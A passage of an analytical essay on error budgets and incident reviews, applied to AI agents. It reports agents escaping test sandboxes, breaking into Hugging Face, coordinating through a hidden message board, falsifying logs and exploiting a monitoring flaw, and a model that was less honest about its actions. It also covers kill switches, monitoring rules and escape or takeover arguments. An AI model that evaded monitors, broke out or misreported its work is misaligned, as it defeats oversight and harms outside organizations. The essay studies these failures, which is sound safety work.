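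Protection could increase harm if people become less careful when they have less to fear. Bond made this argument about pilots. GAIN Working Group E, an aviation group that recommends a just culture, quotes a similar argument from the American Law Institute, that the prospect of punishment gives people "an additional motive to take care". It also quotes the usual reply, that punishment cannot deter someone who is unaware of taking a risk. That reply applies to slips and misunderstandings, but not to someone who knowingly takes a shortcut. This is a good reason for reporting schemes to exclude recklessness from protection, as the American and Danish ones do. It also means that protection may not reduce harm even if it increases reporting.

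There is moderately strong evidence, at least in aviation, that people report more when they are protected from punishment, though the size of the effect is uncertain and who receives the reports may matter as much as the immunity. The evidence that more reporting reduces harm is weak. It consists mainly of individual problems that were fixed after being reported, a plausible mechanism, and a few data series without a comparison group.

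A randomized trial in hospitals could settle the question for medicine. Researchers would randomly choose which wards adopt a written promise not to punish honest mistakes. Reviewers who do not know which wards made the promise would count injuries in a random sample of patients' charts, so that a greater willingness to report could not distort the result. In half of the wards in each group, researchers would also give someone the time and authority to complete repairs. If injuries fell only in wards that had both the promise and the repairs, that would explain why reporting alone often achieves so little.

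Such a trial would have to be large. If wards normally had five preventable injuries per thousand patient days, and the promise reduced them to four, researchers would need about 70,000 patient days in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group would need about eight 25-bed wards for a year. But error rates in Edmondson's units differed tenfold, so a real trial would probably need dozens of wards, and more to test the repairs separately.

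A large software company could run a similar trial more cheaply, because its computers count failed requests whether or not anyone reports them. It could introduce blameless reviews in a random half of its teams, and in the rest a year later. Engineers in the two groups would talk to each other, and some outages would affect both, which would make the comparison less clear. The result would also apply mainly to failures that a machine can count. But the trial would measure harm independently of reporting, which was not possible in Edmondson's study or with the Danish figures.

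## Whether AI failures can be given a tolerated rate

Companies that build or use AI can count some of their failures automatically, as a website counts failed requests, but not all of them.

Suppose the ticket company hands its refunds to an AI agent, which is an AI model that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps. The agent reads a complaint, looks up the train, decides whether the company owes the customer money, and pays if it does. One day the model's provider has an outage, and the agent stops answering. Another day the agent refuses a refund the company owed. Later, to confirm a delay, it logs in to the rail operator's private system without authorization, using a password from an old email.

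The fourth kind of failure is large, irreversible harm, which a refund agent is unlikely to cause. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon, or it might escape human control.

### Five conditions for an error budget

An error budget makes sense only under certain conditions, which an ordinary website mostly meets without anyone having to check:

1. The loss from any one failure is bounded, so it makes sense to add failures up.
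2. Someone can measure the failure rate. Otherwise the team cannot tell how much of its budget is left.
3. Failures are not strongly correlated. If they all come at once, a quiet quarter reveals little about the next one.
4. The people who bear the risk have a say in the target, or can at least take their business elsewhere.
5. Someone can stop the release, and stopping it ends the harm.

| | Outages | Wrong answers and failed tasks | Unauthorized actions | Large irreversible harm |
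| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the loss bounded? | Usually | Depends on the use | Not reliably | No |
| Can anyone measure the rate? | Yes | Yes, if people check the answers | Only for actions that somebody detects | No |
| Are failures mostly independent? | Not among users of the same model | Only partly | No | Nobody knows |
| Do those at risk have a say? | Customers can leave | Customers can leave, if they notice | Often not | Very little |
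| Can someone stop it in time? | Yes | Usually | Sometimes | Perhaps not |

A tolerated rate is easy to set for outages of an AI service. The ticket company can count the requests that the model fails to answer, set a target, and send customers to its staff during an outage. The main difference from an ordinary website is that thousands of businesses may depend on one model and lose it at the same time. A business that cannot tolerate this can arrange to use a second model from another company as a backup, just as it would put its servers in different racks.

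### Wrong answers and stricter targets

When the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the server records a successful request. The ticket company can find the mistake only by having someone check the decision. If 300 checked decisions contain no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%, according to the rule that Eypasch and colleagues gave to surgeons. Showing that it is probably below 0.1% takes 3,000 checks without a mistake, or 250 hours of work at five minutes each. The company should also repeat the checks whenever it switches models, because the new model may make different mistakes.

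High targets are especially hard for agents because their mistakes accumulate over a task. Suppose a refund takes 20 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time independently of the others, and the agent cannot repair a mistake:

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

About 18% of refunds would go wrong. To get 99% of them right, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time, and to get 99.9% right, about 99.995%. Real agents repair some of their mistakes, which improves these figures, but an early mistake can also mislead every later step.

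METR, a research organization that tests AI models, also shows the effect of a stricter standard. It times skilled people on a set of tasks and estimates how long a task can take them before a model's chance of completing it falls to a given level. In May 2026, its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours for a 50% chance of success, but only about 3 hours for an 80% chance.

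METR fits an S-shaped curve to such results. If the curve through these two points held at higher success rates, the model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about four minutes. This figure is only an illustration, because it goes far beyond what METR measured and short tasks can fail for reasons unrelated to length. But a manager would be badly mistaken to read "16 hours" as the length of job she could hand over unchecked.

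Averages also hide differences that matter to the people using an agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes separate scores for several of them. To measure consistency, a tester runs each task several times and finds the share p of runs that succeed. The score is the average over all tasks of:

(2p − 1)²

Suppose one agent handles 80% of refund types correctly every time and fails on the rest every time, so its consistency is 1. Another has an 80% chance of success on every type, so its consistency is only 0.36. Both get 80% of refunds right on average, but the ticket company could use the first agent by sending the types it fails on to staff.

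Predictability is the chance that a randomly chosen success came with higher stated confidence from the agent than a randomly chosen failure. If this score is high, the company could let the agent decide the refunds it is confident about and check the others. Robustness to faults is the agent's accuracy when its tools break, divided by its normal accuracy. If the agent normally gets 80% of refunds right but only 60% when the timetable service is faulty, the score is 0.75.

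Two scores measure safety. One is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule, such as a ban on exposing personal data. The other weights violations by severity, with 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high.

These weights show how hard it is to put all violations on one scale. Suppose that in 1,000 tasks, one agent commits 40 minor violations and another commits two serious ones. A serious violation counts only four times as much as a minor one, so the first agent's total is 10 and the second's is 2, which makes the second look five times safer. But if the minor violations are emails sent to the wrong colleague and the serious ones are erased customer databases, most companies would prefer the first agent.

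*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that agents' failures are often mostly harmless, with a few catastrophic ones. It therefore recommends measuring how often violations happen and how bad they are. It also recommends judging everything an agent did during a task, since an agent could pay the right refund after using someone else's password.

A company can still set an error budget for wrong answers if it limits the harm each one can do. The ticket company could let the agent decide refunds of up to $50 and send larger ones to a person. The worst single mistake would then be small, and the company could decide how many it will tolerate in return for faster service. A hospital that used the same model to choose drug doses could not limit the harm so easily.

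### Unauthorized actions by agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then began a wider review of its models' activity. By late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A failure rate calculated before that review would probably have been far too low.

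Monitoring software can miss actions too. The same report says that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but neither group had verified this. An agent that can find security holes might find one in its monitoring system and use it to hide its failures, which a broken web server does not do.

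People also disagree about what to count. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, argues that an incident should count when an agent attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. This is good advice for the same reason that airlines collect reports of near misses. But counting blocked attempts would make the total much higher without any increase in danger, so a company that had promised to stay under a fixed number would have a reason to resist it.

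Correlation is a more serious obstacle. A company may run hundreds of copies of one model, and whatever leads one copy to break a rule may lead the others to break it too. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 0.1% chance of escaping its test environment on any given day. If the escapes are independent, about one agent escapes every day, and the company notices the problem within a week. If they are perfectly correlated, all 1,000 agents escape at once about every three years. The average rate is the same, but in the correlated case the company has a 91% chance of getting through a quarter with its error budget untouched.

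The organizations that an agent breaks into usually have no say in whether to accept that risk. Hugging Face, for example, could not have protected itself by switching suppliers. The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, thinks AI companies should guarantee that their training will not interfere with anyone else's systems, and he thinks any difficulty in doing so is theirs to solve. thezvi replies that some interference is acceptable if the company can easily pay for the damage and does pay. He considers the case very different if the damage could be catastrophic.

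Heelan's guarantee is a 100% target, which no chemical plant can give its neighbors either. But requiring only compensation would be too weak, because a company could keep breaking into other people's systems for as long as it could afford to pay. British factories must reduce a risk as far as reasonably practicable even when they are insured against it, which seems a fairer rule for AI agents too. A target of zero, with close attention to attempts, would suit unauthorized actions better than an allowance that developers may use up.

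Stopping an agent takes time. Under rules that OpenAI announced in August, its monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert involves a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and are otherwise expected to pause the activity (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). In November OpenAI introduced a central switch called Control Room. It cuts off a research job from further model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and if Control Room itself fails, every job stops (Raj, *Stopped in 35 secs*, 2026).

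The switch works quickly, but people may be slow to decide to use it. Under the August rules, an agent could continue for about an hour in the slowest case. Knight Capital lost its money in less time than that, and a switch could not have recovered it.

### The first critical attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than twenty years, argues that trial and error cannot protect people from the worst kind of failure. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that developers must get safety right the first time they run an AI system capable of killing everyone, because if they fail, nobody will be left to try again.

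Paul Christiano, who used to lead research at OpenAI on making language models act as people intend, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but argued that researchers can learn useful things before it by experimenting on weaker systems and replacing the methods that fail.

OpenAI gives a similar reason for improving its models as people use them. *Safety at every step*, a page on its website, describes safety as ongoing work that draws on real-world feedback. But the company has not claimed that feedback is enough. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), it wrote that because of the possible risk to human existence, "we can't just be reactive".

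The disagreement is mostly about whether lessons from weaker systems apply to a system that could do irreparable harm. Yudkowsky's argument depends on some dangerous faults staying hidden, or not appearing in a form people can learn from, until a system is strong enough for them to be fatal. For instance, a system might behave well only while people can still correct it. For Christiano to be right, dangerous faults must appear early, while they are still visible and survivable. Developers must also repair them before building the next system, and the repairs must keep working as systems improve.

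Recent events offer some support for Christiano's premise. OpenAI found more deception in GPT-6.1 Astra than in the previous model, and did so in internal tests before any customer used it. In September, one of the company's models in training gained limited internet access, and OpenAI contained the incident and closed the gap.

Other evidence favors Yudkowsky. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's leaders write that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If that continues, the most important faults will also be the hardest to see. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI also advises developers to track whether models recognize when they are being tested. A model that recognizes a test could behave differently during it than in actual use.

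A record without catastrophes would be only weak evidence of safety, even if Christiano's premise were entirely correct. If developers released 20 increasingly capable models without a catastrophe, and the next one were just like them, the same rule that applies to surgeons would show only that the risk per model is probably below about 14%, or 1 in 7. The value of gradual deployment therefore has to come from what engineers learn about the causes of small failures. They can still draw the wrong lesson, as NASA did from the damaged seals on the shuttle.

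Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares waiting for clear signs of danger to driving toward a cliff and planning to stop near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should brake early, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. But he also points out that rules which only block dangerous releases would discourage companies from releasing models or giving them tasks on which they might misbehave. People would then know less about what the models can do, and Christiano's side relies on that information.

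Neither premise has been proved, but an error budget would be wrong for this kind of harm under either. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how much earlier and smaller failures can help developers prepare for the first critical attempt, but Christiano does not say that some number of failures at that attempt would be acceptable.

### How AI companies accept the remaining risk

AI companies continue to build more capable models, so they accept some risk of serious harm whether or not they record it. Semafor reported in February 2026 that a new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

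Under British law, a mine owner could not excuse an unsupported roof by showing that the mine next door had one too. Anthropic's position is easier to defend if a pause would only let a more careless company get ahead, since the public would then be no safer. But that argument relies on Anthropic's prediction of what competitors would do, and Anthropic profits from continuing development.

Anthropic also rates the dangers of its models in reports called system cards. The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 said that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if its safeguards were removed. Anthropic nevertheless placed the model below its threshold for helping to create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The card shows which side of the threshold the model is on, but not how likely the company thinks a disaster is.

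Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is no more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to zero, but that the right choices can make them "very small". The blogger thezvi objects, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei does not explain why he believes this, or why he expects to notice if he is wrong. The phrase "very small" is also vague. NASA's managers and engineers might both have called the risk of losing a shuttle small, though their estimates differed by a factor of a thousand.

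OpenAI also states its rules in words rather than numbers. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" model could open new ones. Before OpenAI releases a High model, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it still used this framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks.

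The framework covers risks that are, among other things, measurable. OpenAI can measure a capability by giving a model hacking tasks and counting how many it completes. It has no similar way to measure how often the model would cause a disaster, because that also depends on who uses it, which safeguards fail and how well the victims have protected themselves.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a more demanding procedure. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any large run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for doing tasks successfully. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces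 the idea of a safety case to safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls a full safety case "an aspirational north star" and doubts that a case for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because each new level of capability brings behavior that nobody planned.

According to thezvi, the guidelines ask for written dissents, a full account of the residual risk, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. This process is much closer to formal risk acceptance than letting a model go ahead because nobody objected. Written dissents might also have helped Morton Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch.

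However, the approvers all work for the company and include none of the people who would bear the risk. thezvi would add the board and some of the technical staff, so that one level of management could not decide alone. He also worries about safety cases that list risks one by one, presumably because they would miss dangers nobody has thought of.

The proposal covered only reinforcement learning, but by November, according to Raj, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acted as an agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that models must also pass a safety review before they move from research to internal use, and again before they reach customers. An internal advisory group may take part in these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

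Westover thinks safety cases will fail in practice. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so reviewers will have to rely on unprincipled judgments. They will tend to approve under strong commercial pressure to continue, and companies will go on as before "but now with a stamp of approval". NASA's launch approvals show that this can happen even with capable engineers. Still, his argument is strongest against using a safety case as the only check. A written case that outsiders can criticize is better than an unwritten one, as long as they do not treat it as proof.

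A safety case also needs a standard to meet. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as meaning that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, which leaves open how much risk is unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary risk management as a process in which an organization sets its criteria at the start and compares the risk with them later. An organization that decides what is acceptable only after seeing the results can approve almost any level of risk.

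In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed that companies set numerical limits on how likely a given amount of harm may be, and use those limits to decide which capabilities require which safeguards. They advised against basing individual decisions mainly on risk estimates, because the estimates are too unreliable.

That caution is justified. Suppose a regulator held an AI company to the British limit for risks to the public, a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. Showing from experience alone that the company met this limit would take about 30,000 years without a death. Experts would therefore have to estimate the risk, and they might be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Their figure would still be more useful than "very small", because other experts could dispute it and the company could not quietly change its meaning.

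Another option is to limit something measurable. Westover suggests that American companies could be barred from using models less than six months old for AI research, or allowed to use only a tenth of their end-of-2026 computing power for such research. An inspector could check either limit without estimating the chance of a disaster. But neither limit measures the remaining risk, and a company could obey both and still build something dangerous.

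### OpenAI's pauses and the error-budget freeze

OpenAI has stopped or held back its work several times since the Hugging Face break-in. These decisions resemble the ticket company's freeze in March but started and ended differently.

| | What set it off | What stopped | What had to happen next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The ticket company's freeze | More failures than the agreed number | New releases | A new quarter |
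| OpenAI, August 2026 | The break-in, and signs that a coming model might be at the Critical level | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and the largest planned run for longer | Stronger safeguards and more evidence from smaller runs |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | One model's access to the internet | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Attempts to break out, and repairs |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Worse test results than the previous model | The release of that model | Further training for later models |

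The August pause applied to the latest models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI said it needed the time to test its research systems against attack and extend its monitoring. Other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Help Net Security reports that the new monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

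One reason for this pause came close to a trigger agreed beforehand. OpenAI had defined the Critical level in its framework more than a year earlier, and on August 7 it decided that its coming model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. But the level describes what a model can do, not how often something has gone wrong, and OpenAI had not announced how many break-ins would lead it to stop training.

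OpenAI's September training pause lasted 11 days. The company had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. The company made repairs and resumed training on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors.

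This is a better reason to resume than the start of a new quarter, because OpenAI had tested whether the danger remained. But the company relied on its own test, and "trivially" is a loose standard. A stricter rule would have set the test before the pause began, for example by requiring a certain number of attempts by the strongest available agents with no undetected escape. Even 300 such attempts would show only that the chance of such an escape per attempt was probably below 1%, and a later model might be better at escaping.

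In a separate case, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to thezvi, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor in telling users what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI still hoped to train later models from the same base. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision to cancel as part of the normal course of business.

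The tests presumably produced scores, so a number may well have influenced the decision. OpenAI has publicly described a comparison with the previous model, but not a limit set in advance. A rule that no model may be worse than the last would not ensure that the last one was good enough, though it would be simple and hard to argue with. If the first model was too deceptive, a company could release equally deceptive models for years without breaking the rule.

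None of the three decisions clearly followed from a number agreed beforehand, but that does not make them worse than an error-budget freeze. A team that paused only after its agents had broken into a set number of companies would be allowing harm it should prevent, and OpenAI was right to act on a single escape. The weakness is that outsiders cannot predict what will lead to the next pause. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop whenever continuing would pose an "unacceptable safety risk", and it alone decides when that is.

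Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic said the delay was unrelated to any security incident. A planned delay doesn't require waiting for a failure, but outsiders will find it even harder to judge whether six weeks is enough.

OpenAI has since asked for thresholds that all leading developers would share. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that these developers should agree on common measures of progress and on how much their monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). On November 30 OpenAI proposed basing the thresholds on perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts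 the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

This would give the companies a number to agree on before anything goes wrong, but OpenAI has not proposed any values. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. According to InfoCom, outsiders cannot check the figures OpenAI has published. Perplexity also measures capability rather than harm, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how often they deceive their users.

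OpenAI wants shared rules partly because its September pause came at "a real competitive cost". At the ticket company, the chief technology officer can stop every team at once, so no team gains by ignoring the freeze. Nobody has that authority over AI companies. OpenAI has agreed to let METR and three other organizations examine its models and safeguards from the inside, according to ITPro, but that access does not let them stop its training. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties have approved its safeguards, but such an order would not stop OpenAI's competitors.

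## How AI companies review and report their incidents

In 2025, the year before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a review of a failure that affected its customers. Neither failure involved a model attacking anyone, and each company could stop the problem by reverting a change. The two reviews are therefore a useful baseline for the 2026 reports.

### Two reviews from 2025

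In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and sometimes encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days and published a detailed review on May 2. One cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them, and the new signal weakened an older one that had limited flattery.

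OpenAI also described overruling a warning from some expert testers, who thought the updated model's behavior felt slightly off. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. The company had no test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' vague concern against these good results. It released the update, and later wrote that this was the wrong decision.

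In August and early September 2025, three separate faults in Anthropic's servers made its Claude models give worse answers. One sent some requests to servers set up for another purpose, one occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and one sometimes discarded the most likely next word. The first fault initially misdirected about 0.8% of requests to one model. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic, that share reached 16% in the worst hour.

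In its postmortem of September 17, Anthropic admitted that its tests had missed the decline in Claude's responses, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that users were complaining about. Complaints rose sharply on the day of a routine change, but nobody connected the two at first.

| Part of a postmortem | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic, September 2025 |
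| --- | --- | --- |
| Timeline | From the release to its withdrawal | Dates for each fault and its repair |
| Effects | A description, without a count of affected users | Shares of requests and users affected by the main fault |
| Causes | The training signal, a missing test, and the decision to overrule testers | Three technical faults, and tests that could not detect them |
| Missed warnings | Testers' doubts | Users' complaints |
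| Repairs | Let bad behavior block a release, and test for sycophancy | More sensitive tests, also run on the live service |
| Owner and deadline for each repair | Not published | Not published |

Both reviews include most of the parts Google asks for, and neither blames an employee. Outsiders cannot check whether the companies finished the repairs, though the companies may well track them internally.

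In both cases people noticed problems that the measurements had missed. This is common even in services with many automatic monitors. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. An AI company, like a hospital, therefore depends on the willingness of its staff and users to report problems.

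### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, was supposed to run on computers without internet access, with each agent working alone. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do at their best. The agents found a way to leave one another messages, reached the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, where they copied some private data and code. Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had built only for internal research.

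The timeline below follows OpenAI's technical report, which the company published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and starts repairing the service the agents had misused |
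| July 7 | The hacking tests resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and then to the connection with Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the break-in one day after making the connection. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The quick announcement is only modest evidence of openness, because OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

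OpenAI gave a better example of openness the day before. According to Axios, the company described a separate incident in which it had paused an unreleased model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site.

The delay was inside OpenAI. The attack came about six weeks after the team's observation in late May and two weeks after the on-call decision. The staff who investigated the June alert had identified an improvised message board, but OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about it or did not see its significance.

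### What OpenAI and METR found

OpenAI published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day as its technical report. The summary describes four patterns in the models' behavior: they cheated on tasks, kept going when a task seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted one another's goals.

None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The agents had also worked for an unusually long time because OpenAI wanted to find the limit of their ability, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the board.

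Training had made this worse. OpenAI found cases in which a model was rewarded for getting around the rules of a training task, which strengthened the habit. More serious forms of unauthorized communication also became more frequent during one of the research model's training runs. OpenAI learned this only afterwards, when it searched its records for such behavior.

The remaining causes in OpenAI's account are precautions that it had but did not use in the hacking tests. One was software that reads a model's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) and alerts staff to danger. The other was the set of instructions and checks that OpenAI uses for customers. In preliminary experiments, these instructions and checks reduced the research models' tendency to attack out-of-bounds systems, in the best case by a factor of more than 100.

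In a separate review of the agents' behavior, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 took part in the attack. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the others.

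The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's main explanation is that they were looking for solutions. METR thinks they were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many already had an answer that would have passed, but they wrongly expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and it agrees in its summary that this mistaken expectation led many agents to continue.

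The right fix depends on why the agents broke in. Storing the answers somewhere safer could stop agents that broke in only to steal them, but it would not have stopped agents that were studying the scorer. Telling those agents how the scorer worked, or giving them an acceptable way to report that a task was impossible, might have stopped them.

METR and OpenAI also disagree about whether the records are reliable. METR found clear signs in about 7% of its transcripts that an agent had falsified the record of some of its actions, though only on a small scale. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both can be right only if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. METR adds that more careful falsification would have been harder to find, and that it had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

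When an employee lies about what she did in an ordinary outage, the reviewer can usually compare her account with a computer log that she could not change. This check is less reliable when the account comes from an AI model, because the model may have written to the log.

### What the reports leave out

OpenAI's technical report has a far more detailed timeline than either review from 2025, and it identifies people by role instead of by name. It is weakest on the company's own decisions. On-call staff advised against stopping the test on June 27, but OpenAI does not explain why that seemed sensible to them. It does not say whether they took the activity for normal behavior in a hacking test, or whether they knew what the other team had seen in May. Allspaw asked questions of this kind about Knight Capital. OpenAI says only that it is still reviewing how it detected and responded to the early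 signs.

METR could not fill this gap, because its agreement with OpenAI covered only seven questions about the agents, such as what they did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. It left out the earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the researchers to consider only July 7 to 13. METR gives June 26 as the formal start of the period, but almost every record it read dates from July 7 or later.

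The independent review covered the agents, while OpenAI reviewed itself. The public has only OpenAI's account of the missed warnings that Axios put in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

METR discloses that OpenAI did not pay it but supplied computing credits worth about $400,000, could remove non-public information, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that, apart from the removals it mentions, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. It also admits that it made some drafting choices partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting researchers in after future incidents, though it stands by its conclusions.

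A company can always refuse entry to an investigator who needs its invitation, whereas an airline cannot refuse the National Transportation Safety Board after a crash. But OpenAI let METR return twice when METR pointed out gaps in the data, which made the report much better. A legal power to investigate would have secured the access, but not necessarily the help of staff who knew where to look.

### What OpenAI changed

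| Condition | Change that OpenAI announced |
| --- | --- |
| Models rarely gave up on impossible tasks | Reward them for recognizing a broken task and stopping or asking for help |
| Agents accepted goals from other agents | Train them to distrust unauthorized instructions |
| Nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning during the tests | Require this monitoring whenever the most capable models use tools in training or tests |
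| A failure in one shared service could open a way to the internet | Put several independent barriers in the way |
| Early signs did not reach the right people | Define which behavior staff must escalate, and who may stop or restart a run |

These repairs go well beyond the flaws the agents used, which is a good sign. If OpenAI had only fixed the software, the next group of agents would probably have looked for another flaw, as agents did in July after the company's first repair.

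OpenAI had put some of the changes into effect by August 26, such as the 30-minute rule for severe alerts. It was still developing others, including the severity levels for escalation and software that stops a test when nobody answers an alert. As in 2025, the company named no owners or deadlines.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company writes that it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitors better at recognizing this kind of behavior. Monitors adjusted to this incident should detect it, but may still miss a different one.

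### Disclosures by Anthropic, and a delay in Australia

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured security tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents dated back to April and that harmful software published by one model had run on 15 systems. In an August 31 post, Anthropic said it had halted external security tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

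At both companies, the trouble began in a test that was supposed to be sealed off, and both stopped some work afterwards. The timing suggests that one company's disclosure can lead another to search its records or publish what it finds, although Anthropic may have been about to do so anyway. The number of disclosed incidents is a poor way to compare the two companies because it depends partly on how hard each has looked for them.

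Telling the victim of an intrusion is more urgent than telling the public, because an organization that does not know about the intrusion cannot change its passwords or warn the people whose records it holds. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files. It took much longer to tell the Australian authorities about an incident involving the online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A company may need a few days to find out what its agents did, but it can send a short warning first and the details later.

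### Who is owed a blameless review

The engineers have the strongest claim to blameless treatment. Another person with the same training might also have let the test continue on June 27, since a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity. OpenAI also needs them to explain what they saw and why it did not alarm them.

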